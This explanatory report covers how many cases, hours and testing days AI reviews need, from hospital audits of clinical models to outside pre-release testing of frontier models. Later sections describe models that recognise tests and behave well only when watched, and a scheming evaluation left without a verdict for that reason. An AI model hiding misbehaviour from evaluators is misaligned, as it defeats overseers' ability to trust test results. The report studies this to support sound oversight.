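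They tried this on a language model that extracts facts such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy across 28 categories of fact ranged from 58% to 100%. By a rough calculation, someone who already suspected the worst category would need about 20 cases to show that it missed the 83% standard. In other tests with simulated failures, an auditor who knew where to look needed 15 to 25 cases.

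Passing such an audit proves less than failing it, because a poor search can miss a weak group that exists. The auditor in these experiments was also a program, so the results don't show how well a physician would choose where to look.

Stopping rules can also save computing time. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once the estimate of a model's score is precise enough. In trials planned to ask a model about 200 questions ten times each, the tool cut between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Much of the saving came from plans that repeated every question ten times, which nobody would ask an expert grader to do. The tool is much slower to stop when the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because testers don't want to miss a rare success at a dangerous task.

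### When another case is worth its cost

The 95% standard is a convention, and it takes no account of what a mistake or a delay would cost. An alternative is to keep reviewing for as long as the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the cost of more review and delay. The gain from n more cases is

expected loss of the best decision now − expected loss of the best decision after n more cases.

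More cases are worth something only if they might change the decision.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that a program is sound (fails on 1% of cases) and a 20% chance that it is unsound (fails on 5%). Holding back a sound program costs $100,000, and releasing an unsound one costs $900,000. So, as in the earlier examples, release makes sense only if the program is at least 90% likely to be sound. With no review, the hospital holds it back, for an expected loss of $80,000 (80% of $100,000).

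If 100 such programs each go through a 30-case review, about 59.2 of the 80 sound ones and about 4.3 of the 20 unsound ones get a clean result. A program with a clean result is therefore 93% likely to be sound, and the hospital releases it. Across the 100 programs, this saves 59.2 × $100,000 and costs 4.3 × $900,000, for a net gain of about $2.05 million, or $20,500 per program. Programs with any failures stay on hold, as they would have without the review.

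The same calculation for longer reviews gives the figures below. The hospital chooses the review length in advance and releases the program if, given the results, the program is at least 90% likely to be sound.

| Cases reviewed | Expected gain over no review | Gain from the last 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $35,800 | $35,800 |
| 120 | $60,100 | $24,300 |
| 180 | $68,000 | $7,900 |
| 240 | $73,900 | $5,900 |
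| 300 | $76,200 | $2,300 |

Suppose every 60 cases cost $5,000, mostly because they delay the launch. The hospital should then plan on 240 cases, or 12 hours of reading, since the next 60 would cost more than they are worth. If the only cost per 60 cases were three hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour, it should plan on 300 cases and perhaps more.

A strong opinion beforehand makes review less valuable. If the hospital had been 99% sure that the program was sound, it would have released it with an expected loss of $9,000, so no review, however long, could have been worth more than that. This limit holds only if the 99% is calibrated, and an overconfident expert will undervalue further review.

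Kaur uses the same logic to decide how strong a clean result must be. The result has to lower the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor that depends on the starting odds and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to hold back a safe one. For the hospital above, 20 clean cases are enough to justify release. If it had started with even odds, it would need 54. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts from even odds, considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and wants to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate. The regulator needs 915 clean prompts because the two rates are so close.

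Prior information can therefore justify a shorter review, but some people leave it out to be cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this can backfire when the result is used in a later decision. For example, after 59 clean cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5%, but someone who initially treated every rate as equally likely should now expect a rate of about 1.6%. A hospital that uses 5% in its cost calculation would assume about three times as many failures as it expects, and might reject a good program.

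Medical statisticians have begun to use this approach for models that predict a patient's risk. In *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death soon after a heart attack. They estimated that testing it on 1,000 American patients before deciding whether to use it would be worth as much as correctly identifying 806 more high-risk patients a year across the United States. Beyond about 4,000 patients, more data added little. No expert panel could read nearly that many cases, but this kind of study gets the right answers from recorded deaths. A related method in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* sets the sample size by the probability that the study will identify the best option.

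### Cases that don't represent real use

All these formulas assume that the cases are a random sample of those the system is intended to handle. If they are not, an error-free result may be no guide to how the system will perform. A fracture-detection program tested only on adults could fail on every child, and testing it on more adult X-rays would not reveal the problem.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which is about testing AI in safety-related uses, notes that testers' existing cases often don't follow the distribution of real conditions. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. By one measure, the prompts within a set were about three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. The sets may still resemble what attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection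 of real attacks to compare them with.

Even a random sample can include too few cases from an important group. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays are of children, 299 random cases will include about 15. If the program makes no errors on those 15, reviewers can rule out only failure rates of 18% or higher among children. A program that fails on one child in ten and never on adults has an overall failure rate of 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of showing no failures in 299 random cases. To rule out a 1% failure rate among children, reviewers need 299 children's X-rays. Doing the same for five such groups takes 1,495 cases and 75 person-hours.

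Cases also need to be independent of one another. Ten notes from the same physician tend to share a style, so if the program handles one badly, it may well handle the others badly too. Stevenson gives the usual correction, which multiplies the number of cases by

1 + (b − 1) × ρ,

where b is the number of cases from each source and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten notes per physician and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and 299 notes become 569. Kaur cautions that the correction is only approximate for clean runs. It is still a good reason to take a few notes each from many physicians.

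A language model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs even at the setting meant to make answers least random, and notes that one to three runs per prompt can miss them. To estimate an overall failure rate, an expert usually learns more from one answer to each of 300 prompts than from ten answers to each of 30. Repeating a prompt helps when that particular prompt matters, as with a request for a dangerous recipe.

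Reports of test results don't always make clear what counts as a case. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, for which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but Anthropic didn't report how many of those were bad. Readers therefore can't work out the share of bad responses, which is what users would encounter.

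### Failures too rare to sample

For severe harms, even a failure rate of one in 10,000 may be far too high. Ruling out that rate takes 29,956 clean cases, or about 1,500 hours of review at three minutes each. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit for a test, and an expert would need 5,000 hours to read that many answers. A clean result at that size still can't halve the odds of danger if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Yet failures this rare will occur in widely used models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion people running AI agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

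Researchers have found ways to estimate rates this low from fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that uses a version of the model altered to misbehave far more often. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. Each one then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, and the estimate for the original model is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does produce, a problem *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* discusses. Because each estimate covers a single prompt, software has to grade most of the answers.

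Evaluators can also extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to draw out a harmful answer, even when the chance was tiny. They transformed the ten highest probabilities so that they should fall roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts, then extended the line to predict the worst prompt's probability in a much larger set. With 900 prompts, 86% of their forecasts about misuse for a set of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. About a third of the forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were too low, which understates the risk. A factor of ten is also a wide margin for a go/no-go decision, but the forecasts can still show which risks deserve an expert's time.

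### Attackers and models that recognise tests

Random sampling measures what happens to a typical user, but an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random. If one prompt in a million makes a model explain how to culture a pathogen, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it.

A deliberate search by a skilled person can be better evidence than thousands of random prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 answers, none of them harmful, to lower the odds as much if dangerous models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and acceptable models 0.05%. But the campaign counts as one trial, however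 many prompts the tester types, because each prompt builds on the last. Its value also depends on knowing that it would work on a dangerous model. Testers can check this by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability, but Kaur found that almost no developers report the result of such a check.

The formulas fail if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Suppose reviewers think a model is 80% likely to be safe, 15% likely to be unsafe in a way that tests can reveal, and 5% likely to be unsafe but well behaved whenever it detects a test. Clean cases gradually rule out the 15% but not the 5%, so the reviewers' confidence that the model is safe can't rise above 80/85, or 94%, however many cases they read. That would be enough if a wrong go were nine times as bad as a wrong no-go, because the threshold would be 90%. If it were 99 times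 as bad, the threshold would be 99%, and the reviewers would need evidence from conditions that the model can't distinguish from real use.

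## How many hours does a hospital audit of an AI model take?

In the best-documented case, auditing AI models for one part of a hospital took an average of 115 person-hours, spread over 8 to 10 months. Clinicians spent about seven of those hours judging patients. Most of the rest went to obtaining data, persuading colleagues to take part and writing code. This evidence is directly relevant to deployment decisions because it comes from reviews of whole systems that hospitals were using or considering. But few hospitals publish their hours, and the most detailed records come from large academic centres.

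### The Stanford audit

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. Stanford's hospital wanted to use such a model to identify patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care a seriously ill person wants. One model came from Epic, the company that makes the hospital's records software, and used 46 pieces of information about each patient. The other was built at Stanford, used 13,189 pieces of information, and ran only on hospitalized patients. The team tested Epic's model in primary care, and both models in inpatient oncology and hospital medicine (the general wards).

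The auditors checked the predictions against clinicians' judgment so they wouldn't have to wait a year or two to see which patients died. They asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. If the clinician said no, the patient counted as high-risk.

| Person-hours spent on | Primary care | Inpatient oncology | Hospital medicine |
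|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating how many patients to include | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Ethics approval | 9 | – | – |
| Requests to clinicians, and chocolates for them | 51 | – | 44 |
| Clinicians' answers and recording them | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Processing and analysing data | 41 | 58 | 44 |
| Extracting predictions, presenting results, survey | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Total reported | 145 | 88 | 111 |

These are estimates, and in the last two columns the tasks add up to slightly more than the reported total.

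Clinicians took about one minute to answer for each patient in primary care and about two in oncology. In primary care, 70 clinicians gave 344 answers in about six hours in total, or five minutes per clinician. The auditors spent another 51 hours getting those answers, because they had to work out which patients each clinician knew, write to 79 clinicians and arrange chocolates to encourage replies. In oncology, two physicians on the audit team answered for all their own patients, so the team didn't have to persuade anyone to take part.

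Analysis took the most time, at 48 hours on average, while presenting the results took about one hour. About 40 of the 115 hours went to iteration, mostly one team member reworking code and slides. Lu and colleagues think a repeat audit could avoid those hours and take about 75.

Stanford's audit of two models took an average of 115 hours for each of three settings. That comes to 344 hours in total, or somewhat less if a task such as designing the survey served all three. In Scientific American, Nigam Shah, one of the auditors, mistakenly gives 115 hours as the time needed to audit both models.

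One person working full time could do 115 hours of work in about three weeks. The team averaged about three hours a week per setting because people had other duties and often had to wait for one another. Ethics approval took nine hours of work and more than five weeks. Lu and colleagues believe a hospital with an established process could finish in a few weeks, but they haven't tested this. Some of the waiting is hard to avoid, because the two oncologists collected their 225 answers over seven months, as patients came into their care. A faster audit would have needed more oncologists or older cases.

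### What the hours bought

The audit showed that the two models would have behaved very differently on the same wards.

| Setting and model | High-risk patients the model flagged | Flagged patients who were high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 25 of 68 (37%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Oncology, Epic | 28 of 105 (27%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Oncology, Stanford | 70 of 79 (89%) | 70 of 85 (82%) |
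| Hospital medicine, Epic | 26 of 133 (20%) | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 68 of 99 (69%) | 68 of 85 (80%) |

Clinicians usually agreed when either model flagged a patient, but Epic's model missed most of the patients they considered high-risk. This was partly because its cutoff was higher. In oncology and hospital medicine, Epic's model flagged patients at a predicted risk of 45%, and Stanford's at 25%. A hospital could lower Epic's cutoff and accept more false alarms. However, Epic's model was also less well calibrated. In oncology, clinicians rated three times as many patients high-risk as its probabilities implied, compared with 1.7 times for Stanford's.

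The overall figures didn't show how poorly Epic's model performed for one group of patients. Among high-risk oncology patients recorded as Hispanic or Latino with race "Other", it flagged 2 of 22, and none of the 13 men. It flagged 28 of the other 92 high-risk patients (30%). If it had flagged these men at the same rate, the chance of missing all 13 would have been about 1%.

That calculation makes the result look a little too certain. The auditors compared many subgroups, so a few were bound to look bad by chance. They also counted some patients again when they returned to hospital, so there may have been fewer than 13 different men. But Epic's model also missed all four high-risk men from this group in the other two settings.

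The smallest sample the auditors planned for would not have revealed the problem. They wanted enough patients to measure overall model calibration to within roughly a third. Their targets fit the formula

n ≈ 44 × (1 − q) / q,

where q is the share of patients who are high-risk. They expected a share of 70% in oncology, which gives 19 patients. In the oncology data for Epic's model, 22 of 150 records belonged to high-risk patients in the Hispanic "Other" group, so a sample of 19 would contain about three of them on average. A model that flags 30% of high-risk patients would miss all three about a third of the time, so missing them would prove very little. The extra 206 answers that the two oncologists gave took them only about seven hours.

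### How far to trust the audit

The audit measured whether the models agreed with clinicians, who don't always predict death well. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which the surprise question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within a year. Epic's model may therefore have underestimated the risk for Hispanic men, or clinicians may have overestimated it. The auditors think the first explanation is more likely but say they can't be certain. Recorded deaths would have shown which was right, but using them would have required a much longer wait or a test on older patients.

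Clinicians could also see the Stanford model's flag in the records system while they answered, because the hospital was already using the model. One of the two oncologists sometimes looked at the flag for patients with rarer cancers. AI advice can pull clinicians' judgments towards it, so this probably made the Stanford model look somewhat better than it was. The clinicians could not see Epic's predictions.

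Missing data also shrank the sample. Of 202 usable answers in oncology, the team could match only 150 to Epic's predictions and about 115 to Stanford's. If the unmatched patients differed from the rest, the results could be biased in either direction.

The auditors then surveyed the people who would decide whether to use the models. All ten responses cited overall and subgroup performance as factors that would affect the decision, and nine cited model calibration. Two of the five oncology responses mentioned the small sample. The survey is weak evidence that the audit improved any decision. The decision makers who saw the results were all co-authors of the paper, and two of them had supplied the oncology answers. The survey also did not establish what they would have decided without the audit.

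### FURM assessments and the queue

Stanford has since built a standing process for reviewing AI tools, which it calls a FURM assessment, for fair, useful and reliable models. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe its three stages:

- **What and why.** The team defines the problem, simulates how much the tool would help given the staff available to act on its output, projects the costs and interviews people about ethical concerns.
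- **How.** The team works out how to test the model on the hospital's own data, install it and fit it into daily work.
- **Impact.** The team plans how to evaluate the tool in use, monitor it and retire it if necessary.

When the paper was written, the team had completed the first stage for six proposed uses, and two had advanced. One screens for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, and the other helps with documentation and billing codes. Accuracy was rarely the main obstacle for the others. A tool for detecting heart attacks in the emergency department would have affected only about 150 patients a year, too few to justify the cost. Another, meant to keep cancer patients out of the emergency department, required full-time nurses.

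Callahan and colleagues don't report person-hours, but they do say how fast the team can work. It has enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment each month, and it plans to have two under way at any time. Little's law, a standard result about queues, connects these numbers:

reviews in progress = reviews finished per month × months each review takes.

With two audits in progress at a time and one finished each month, each audit must take about two months. A tool that goes through all three stages in sequence would then spend about six months in review.

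The law also shows how rejected proposals use up capacity. If one proposal in three advances, as in the first six, the team does three first-stage reviews for every tool that continues, plus two more stages for that tool. Each tool therefore takes five months of capacity, which limits the team to about 2.4 tools a year. To meet its goal of seeing three to five through to deployment, the team would have to speed up, hire people or screen out weak proposals before the first stage.

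To save effort, Stanford reviewed only the ethical questions before a pilot when it considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* also describes a later process for deciding which tools need an assessment, so that some, such as software for transcribing meetings, can skip it. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* gives a separate timetable of 30 days for the ethics work, with interviews of 8 to 10 people for each tool. The assessments were still in use in January 2026, when Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* reported that top executives attend the governing committees instead of sending delegates.

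*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticises FURM for not basing its go/no-go decision on a specific performance test. The paper proposes such a test, so its criticism may be biased, but it has some merit. A team can complete every part of an assessment without agreeing beforehand on a failure rate that would stop the launch.

Other hospital groups aim for faster decisions. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, aims to get from idea to go/no-go decision in 30 days, according to the American Hospital Association's guide. At that speed, Stanford's team could finish one review a month while working on one at a time. The guide doesn't say how often Intermountain meets its target. Committees can also use a lot of staff time in a short period. Each hour that CommonSpirit's full committee meets takes 25 person-hours. CommonSpirit has rejected 17 proposed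 uses so far.

### Silent trials

A silent trial can catch faults that tests on stored data miss, before they affect any patient.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model used ultrasound images to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. It had scored an AUROC of 0.90 on images from the original data. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

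From August to December 2020, a separate research team in Toronto recorded the model's predictions for new patients. The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen cutoff, the model labelled all 523 kidney scans as obstructed, although only 136 were.

The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting the model for age and side barely helped. The larger problem was that the model was trained on JPEG files and the new scans were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the model's AUROC rose to 0.85. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients, in which its AUROC was 0.91. It now caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed ones.

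Reviewers could notice a failure this complete in less than five months. Given its earlier performance, the model should have flagged roughly half of the kidneys in the first trial, so the chance of it flagging ten in a row, from ten different infants, was about one in 2,000. Reviewers could have seen that something was wrong without knowing which infants later had surgery. A longer trial is more useful for finding smaller errors, which requires confirmed outcomes and enough patients in each group.

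Kwong and colleagues don't report how many hours their trial took, which makes it hard for another hospital to plan one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that silent trials have received less attention than model development or formal clinical studies. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the Toronto trial and the review, calls for international guidelines.

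### Reviews of language-model tools

Language models make an audit harder to define because clinicians can ask them for almost anything. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe the launch of Scout at Duke University's health system. Scout answers questions about a patient's record and cites its sources. To handle its range of uses, Duke reviewed the tool as a whole and then particular uses of it.

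Duke ran a randomised trial of Scout from September to December 2025. A security review followed from January to early April 2026, and the compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms approved Scout by April 27. Clinicians across the health system got access on July 9, about ten months after the trial began. Before then, several hundred people had used Scout under a research protocol.

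A manual check of 187 of Scout's claims during the trial found no fabrications, which is consistent with a fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%. Testing after the approvals found a rare fault that could have let Scout answer without supporting evidence, and Duke fixed it before the full launch.

Clinicians can save a prompt in Scout and share it, and the evidence Duke requires grows with the number of users.

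| Who may use the saved prompt | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Its author | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the author checks every output |
| Up to about 5 people | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, over at least 5 patients |
| About 6 to 20 people | At least 30 runs, also scored for safety |
| Everyone eligible | Central approval and continuing automated checks |

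At three minutes a case, the five-patient test takes a clinician 15 minutes and the 30-run test an hour and a half. The smaller test is weak. If each patient counts as a pass or a fail, a prompt must pass all five to score above 85%, and one that fails 30% of the time would do that about one time in six. Thirty runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of 10%. These limits may be reasonable for a handful of users who read every output carefully, but Yeh and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated them. By August 2026, users had saved 752 prompts, and two had completed approval for the whole health system.

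In one of Duke's reviews, in April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that Scout sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke then told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, a fix that took until June.

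Training also takes clinicians' time. Duke's required course lasts about 11 minutes, and 2,671 clinicians had finished it by August 6. That comes to about 490 person-hours, more than the whole Stanford audit took.

The largest published count of expert hours comes from a supplier, Canvas Medical, which tested Hyperscribe, its tool for turning recorded consultations into notes and orders. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing scoring criteria for 823 cases. The clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes per case, but the total averages 67 minutes per case. That total includes training, and at least two clinicians worked on each case. The paper's costs imply a rate of about $100 an hour, or roughly $92,000 for the clinicians' time.

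This approach takes a lot of clinician time at the start and less later. Software used the clinicians' criteria to score seven versions of Hyperscribe, so the expert time comes to about 131 hours per version. Testing another version costs about $3,600 in computing and need not take any more clinician time. This saves time only while the criteria cover the mistakes that new versions make. A hospital would also want evidence of its own, because Canvas was evaluating its own product.

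*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes the other extreme, a one-hour session before launch. The hospital's ethics committee had classed the project as a practice study, so it could go live without a formal trial protocol. Clinicians were also free not to use the tool.

### Hospitals with few staff

A small hospital can't scale an audit down in proportion to its size. Writing the code and planning the analysis take about as long for 200 patients as for 2,000. If repeating the Stanford audit took 75 hours, that would be about three minutes per patient for a tool that affects 1,400 people in its first year, and half an hour per patient for one that affects 150. Small hospitals also collect cases more slowly. A hospital with a quarter as many cancer patients as Stanford's two oncologists saw would need more than two years to gather 225 answers.

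Small hospitals also have less money for the work. In a Black Book Research survey of 182 American hospital leaders, the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its combined IT and quality budget for 2026 on AI governance and safety (Pennic, 2025). The share was 6.8% at large health systems and 2.3% at small hospitals, whose budgets are already smaller (Advisory Board, 2025). Only 22% of the leaders were confident that they could give a regulator or insurer a full account of an AI system within 30 days.

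In Healthcare Innovation's *Experts* (2025), Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he did not believe any American health system was capable of validating an AI algorithm in clinical use. The Stanford and Toronto teams show that hospitals can find serious faults before relying on a model, but both teams had data scientists. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that fitting one model into a hospital's work costs more than $200,000, so a small hospital may struggle to pay for both the tool and the audit.

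Published figures probably understate the difficulty, because the hospitals with the least time are the least likely to take part in research. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* studied the introduction of AI for chest scans in England's National Health Service. Ten of the 12 hospital networks joined the study. The other two, one of which was having serious trouble with the rollout, felt they didn't have the capacity to take part.

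A small hospital could use another hospital's audit, but it would still need some checks of its own. The Toronto model failed because of a file format, a fault that no audit elsewhere would have caught. A short silent trial on a few dozen local patients could find that kind of fault without taking much of the clinicians' time, but it would provide little evidence about rare errors.

Many AI features get no review. Digital Health Insights reports that they are being turned on in products hospitals already have under contract, so the committees that assess new AI tools don't see them. One hospital leader said that even for tools that did go through approval, the business case had left out the continuing costs of training, governance and compliance.

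## How long do outside testers get with a frontier model, and how long should they get?

In most documented cases, outside testers have had between three working days and three weeks with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) before its release. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days (four weeks). That is a sensible minimum when testers have to design new experiments, though some experiments may need longer. Access just before release cannot prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still training or testing it. This evidence concerns whole systems, but most of it is in calendar time, not person-hours.

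### Documented access windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes access times from testers' reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. The compilation was made with AI and then spot-checked. The testers include METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own; SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks; and UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) and CAISI, the British and American governments' testing bodies.

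| Model and release date | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
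| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The compilation includes only models with a published figure, so typical windows could be longer or shorter. It stops in April 2026, so it excludes models released late that year. Some earlier testing lasted longer. Red-teamers worked on versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch, but OpenAI didn't state how long each person had access.

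A developer also needs time to act on what testers find. METR finished testing o1-preview on September 9, 2024, three days before OpenAI released it. For GPT-5, METR got its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and had preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release. If those six days count, GPT-5 had exactly 20 business days between first access and release. No other model in the table is known to have had that many.

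Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers who start early get more time, but their checkpoint may differ from the released model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio divided its eight days with GPT-5.5 between two checkpoints. A developer could reduce the problem by giving testers an early checkpoint to build their experiments on, then a few days to repeat them on the final one.

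Extra testers can't always make up for a short testing period, because some steps have to be done in order. Testers may need to design an experiment, run it, find that the model misunderstood the task, correct the instructions and run it again.

### What testers can do in a week

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes three levels of testing and gives the institute's estimates of how long different tests take.

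| Level | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Try by hand to draw out capabilities, develop new attacks and do some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Do full expert red-teaming, and sometimes study whether the model helps people cause harm | Several weeks |

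A worrying result at one level leads to testing at the next, so testing a model at all three levels would take a month or more. On this schedule, the three working days the institute had with Claude Opus 4.6 would cover only light tests, with no time for quality checks or a report. The institute may work faster now than when it wrote the estimates, but a few days still leaves little time to follow up a surprising result.

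In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They also said they often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests. Testers have an interest in asking for more access, and Axios doesn't name the ones who complained about time. Still, the complaint is consistent with the short testing windows documented for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

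Sharing a connection to the model can make testing take much longer, as a hypothetical example shows. A tester wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean runs. Each run is a long task that takes 200 requests to the model, so the whole test takes 599,000 requests. The connection accepts 100 requests a minute, so a tester with sole use of it would finish in a little over four days. If four testers shared it equally, each would need almost 17 days. In a seven-day window, each could complete only 1,260 runs, enough to rule out a failure rate of about 0.24%. Raising the request limit would help these testers as much as lengthening the window.

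Testers have to do some preparation before they get access to a model. Many frontier models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them, and harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a developer had asked for a test in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Fifty flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone had run the test on a model.

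Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testing windows are short and access is limited because companies give outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. This may make it hard for testers to insist on more time.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing verdict

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. A scheming model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo received a first checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5, twelve days after Apollo's first access, and Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than that.

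According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical commentary, the model too often recognised when it was being tested, so good behaviour would have proved little. Apollo would have needed new experiments to get around this. The system card, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, states that Apollo expected these to take "a significant amount of time" and therefore decided not to provide a formal assessment. The quoted phrase gives no number of days, so the case does not show that four weeks would have been enough.

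The release may have been justified, because Anthropic had other evidence. UK AISI and CAISI had tested the model, and Anthropic had done its own alignment assessment, which covered the model's awareness of being tested. But the commentary argues that Apollo's inability to get meaningful results should have caused alarm, and that Anthropic treated it as a minor procedural detail.

When a report describes testing in general terms, readers can easily miss that a tester gave no verdict. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. According to Anthropic's report, an assessment drawing on several sources, including "external testing", "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The external testing may not refer to Apollo's, but a reader who knew only that Apollo had received the model could wrongly assume that Apollo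 had looked for such goals and found none.

A numerical example illustrates the difference between approval and no verdict. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe, and a completed test would clear 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones.

| What the developer hears | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| The testers cleared it | 97.6% |
| No verdict, which is equally likely for safe and unsafe models | 90% |
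| No verdict, which is twice as likely for unsafe models | 82% |

In the second row, the developer has learned nothing. The third row could apply if unsafe models were more likely to recognise tests and so make them inconclusive, in which case the missing verdict would be weak evidence that the model is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe model is 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is safe, and should release only the model that testers cleared. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and the developer could release the model in all three cases. A developer can reasonably release a model without a verdict only if it would have released the model without asking for one.

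Treating a missing verdict as approval would also give developers an incentive to avoid unfavourable verdicts by giving testers too little time to reach any verdict. UK AISI considered the science too young for even a completed outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

### Why developers keep windows short

Longer testing occupies a developer's staff and can delay a launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a company has to assign employees to oversee outside testers, and that the employees who know how to give outsiders secure access may not have time. Delay can also weaken a company's market position. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission.

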